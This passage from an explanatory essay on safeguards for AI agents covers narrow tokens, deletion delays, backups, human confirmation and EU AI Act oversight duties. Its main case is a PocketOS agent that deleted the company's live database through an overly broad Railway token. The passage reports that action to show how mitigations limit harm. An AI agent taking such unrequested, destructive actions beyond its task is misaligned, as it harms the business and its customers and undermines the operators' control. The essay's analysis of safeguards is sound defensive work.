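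Staged deployment has worked well for Waymo so far, but cars are unusually well suited to it. A crash is easy to notice and rarely harms more than a few people, and human drivers provide a standard for comparison. A utility could start an agent on one small district, where a wrong command would cut off a few thousand homes. But the early stages would provide little evidence of how the agent would behave in a cascade across a whole region, and the stakes would rise sharply at the last stage.

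### Making actions reversible

The remaining safeguards limit the harm from mistakes an agent will sometimes make. Rabanser and colleagues observe that certification in safety-critical industries requires systems to limit how severe failures can be, which is separate from making failures rare. For software, the main methods are narrow permissions, delays before destructive actions, and backups kept elsewhere.

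PocketOS had no effective version of any of the three measures when its agent sent a single command to delete the company's live data. The table shows what each one would probably have done.

| Measure | Likely result | Enough alone? |
|---|---|---|
| A token that can only change web domains | Railway refuses the deletion | Yes |
| A token limited to one project or environment | Railway still accepts the command if the token covers live data | Perhaps not |
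| Confirmation from a person through a separate channel | Someone at PocketOS sees the request first | Only if that person reads it carefully |
| A 48-hour delay before deletion | PocketOS cancels the deletion | Yes |
| Recent backups held elsewhere | PocketOS loses hours of bookings instead of months | No, because the service still goes down |

According to Abdelwahab's description, Railway's narrower tokens mostly limited where a token worked, but PocketOS needed one that limited which operations it could perform. Crane complained of this and wants providers to let customers restrict tokens by operation as well as by environment. A domain-only token would have prevented the deletion, but only if someone had thought about that token beforehand, and the agent might also have found another key.

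If only one measure is adopted, the 48-hour delay is the better choice. It would have worked whichever key the agent used and whatever it believed about the volume. Crane was contacting Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so he would have had almost two days to spare. Railway already delayed deletions made through its website, so extending the delay to deletions made by programs was a small change.

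Confirmation is weaker because it relies on someone's attention, which approval fatigue can reduce. Crane asks for a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. This step would have given PocketOS a good chance of stopping a deletion that nobody had requested, especially if the message named the live database.

Railway eventually recovered the data, but that took days, and the backups PocketOS relied on didn't help in the meantime. A backup protects data from an agent only if the command that destroys the original can't also affect the copy.

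Railway now also offers agents a connection with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, so that no key has to be stored in a file. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong database, so Abdelwahab's claim that the connection makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" goes too far. Another Railway feature is more useful against honest mistakes because it shows the user a list of proposed changes before any takes effect.

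Delays also have limits. If an agent deletes old tax records, the company may not look for them until long after the 48 hours have passed, so it needs older backups as well as recent ones. In physical systems, restoring the earlier state may be impossible. A utility can save a relay's old settings and put them back, but it can't unburn a transformer. For actions that could cause that kind of damage, it has to rely on a shield or deny the agent access.

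### Legal duties in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act will make some of these safeguards compulsory. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, stop it safely, and stay aware of automation bias. High-risk uses include deciding who can get credit and serving as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas or water. Military systems are exempt.

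These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as power supply and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. As of late 2026, Article 14 therefore doesn't bind anyone. When it does, a stop button will help with mistakes that unfold slowly, but not with a deletion that takes nine seconds.

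The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It is unclear whether a blackout that ended the next day would count as irreversible. Because this duty covers only high-risk systems, it will have little effect until the postponed rules apply. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Neither duty covers ordinary near misses, though reporting them could alert other operators before anyone gets hurt.

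Industry rules often cover agents already, because they apply to a company whatever technology it uses. The American rule that Knight Capital broke requires brokers to have automatic limits on their orders, including any placed by an agent. American grid standards require certified human operators in the control rooms that run the high-voltage network, so a utility can't leave an agent to run one alone. The federal road-safety regulator requires companies to report crashes involving driverless cars, and the Waymo studies depend on those reports. No comparable rule seems to have required a 48-hour delay or a domain-only token at PocketOS, where a small company and its cloud provider were free to choose the safeguards.
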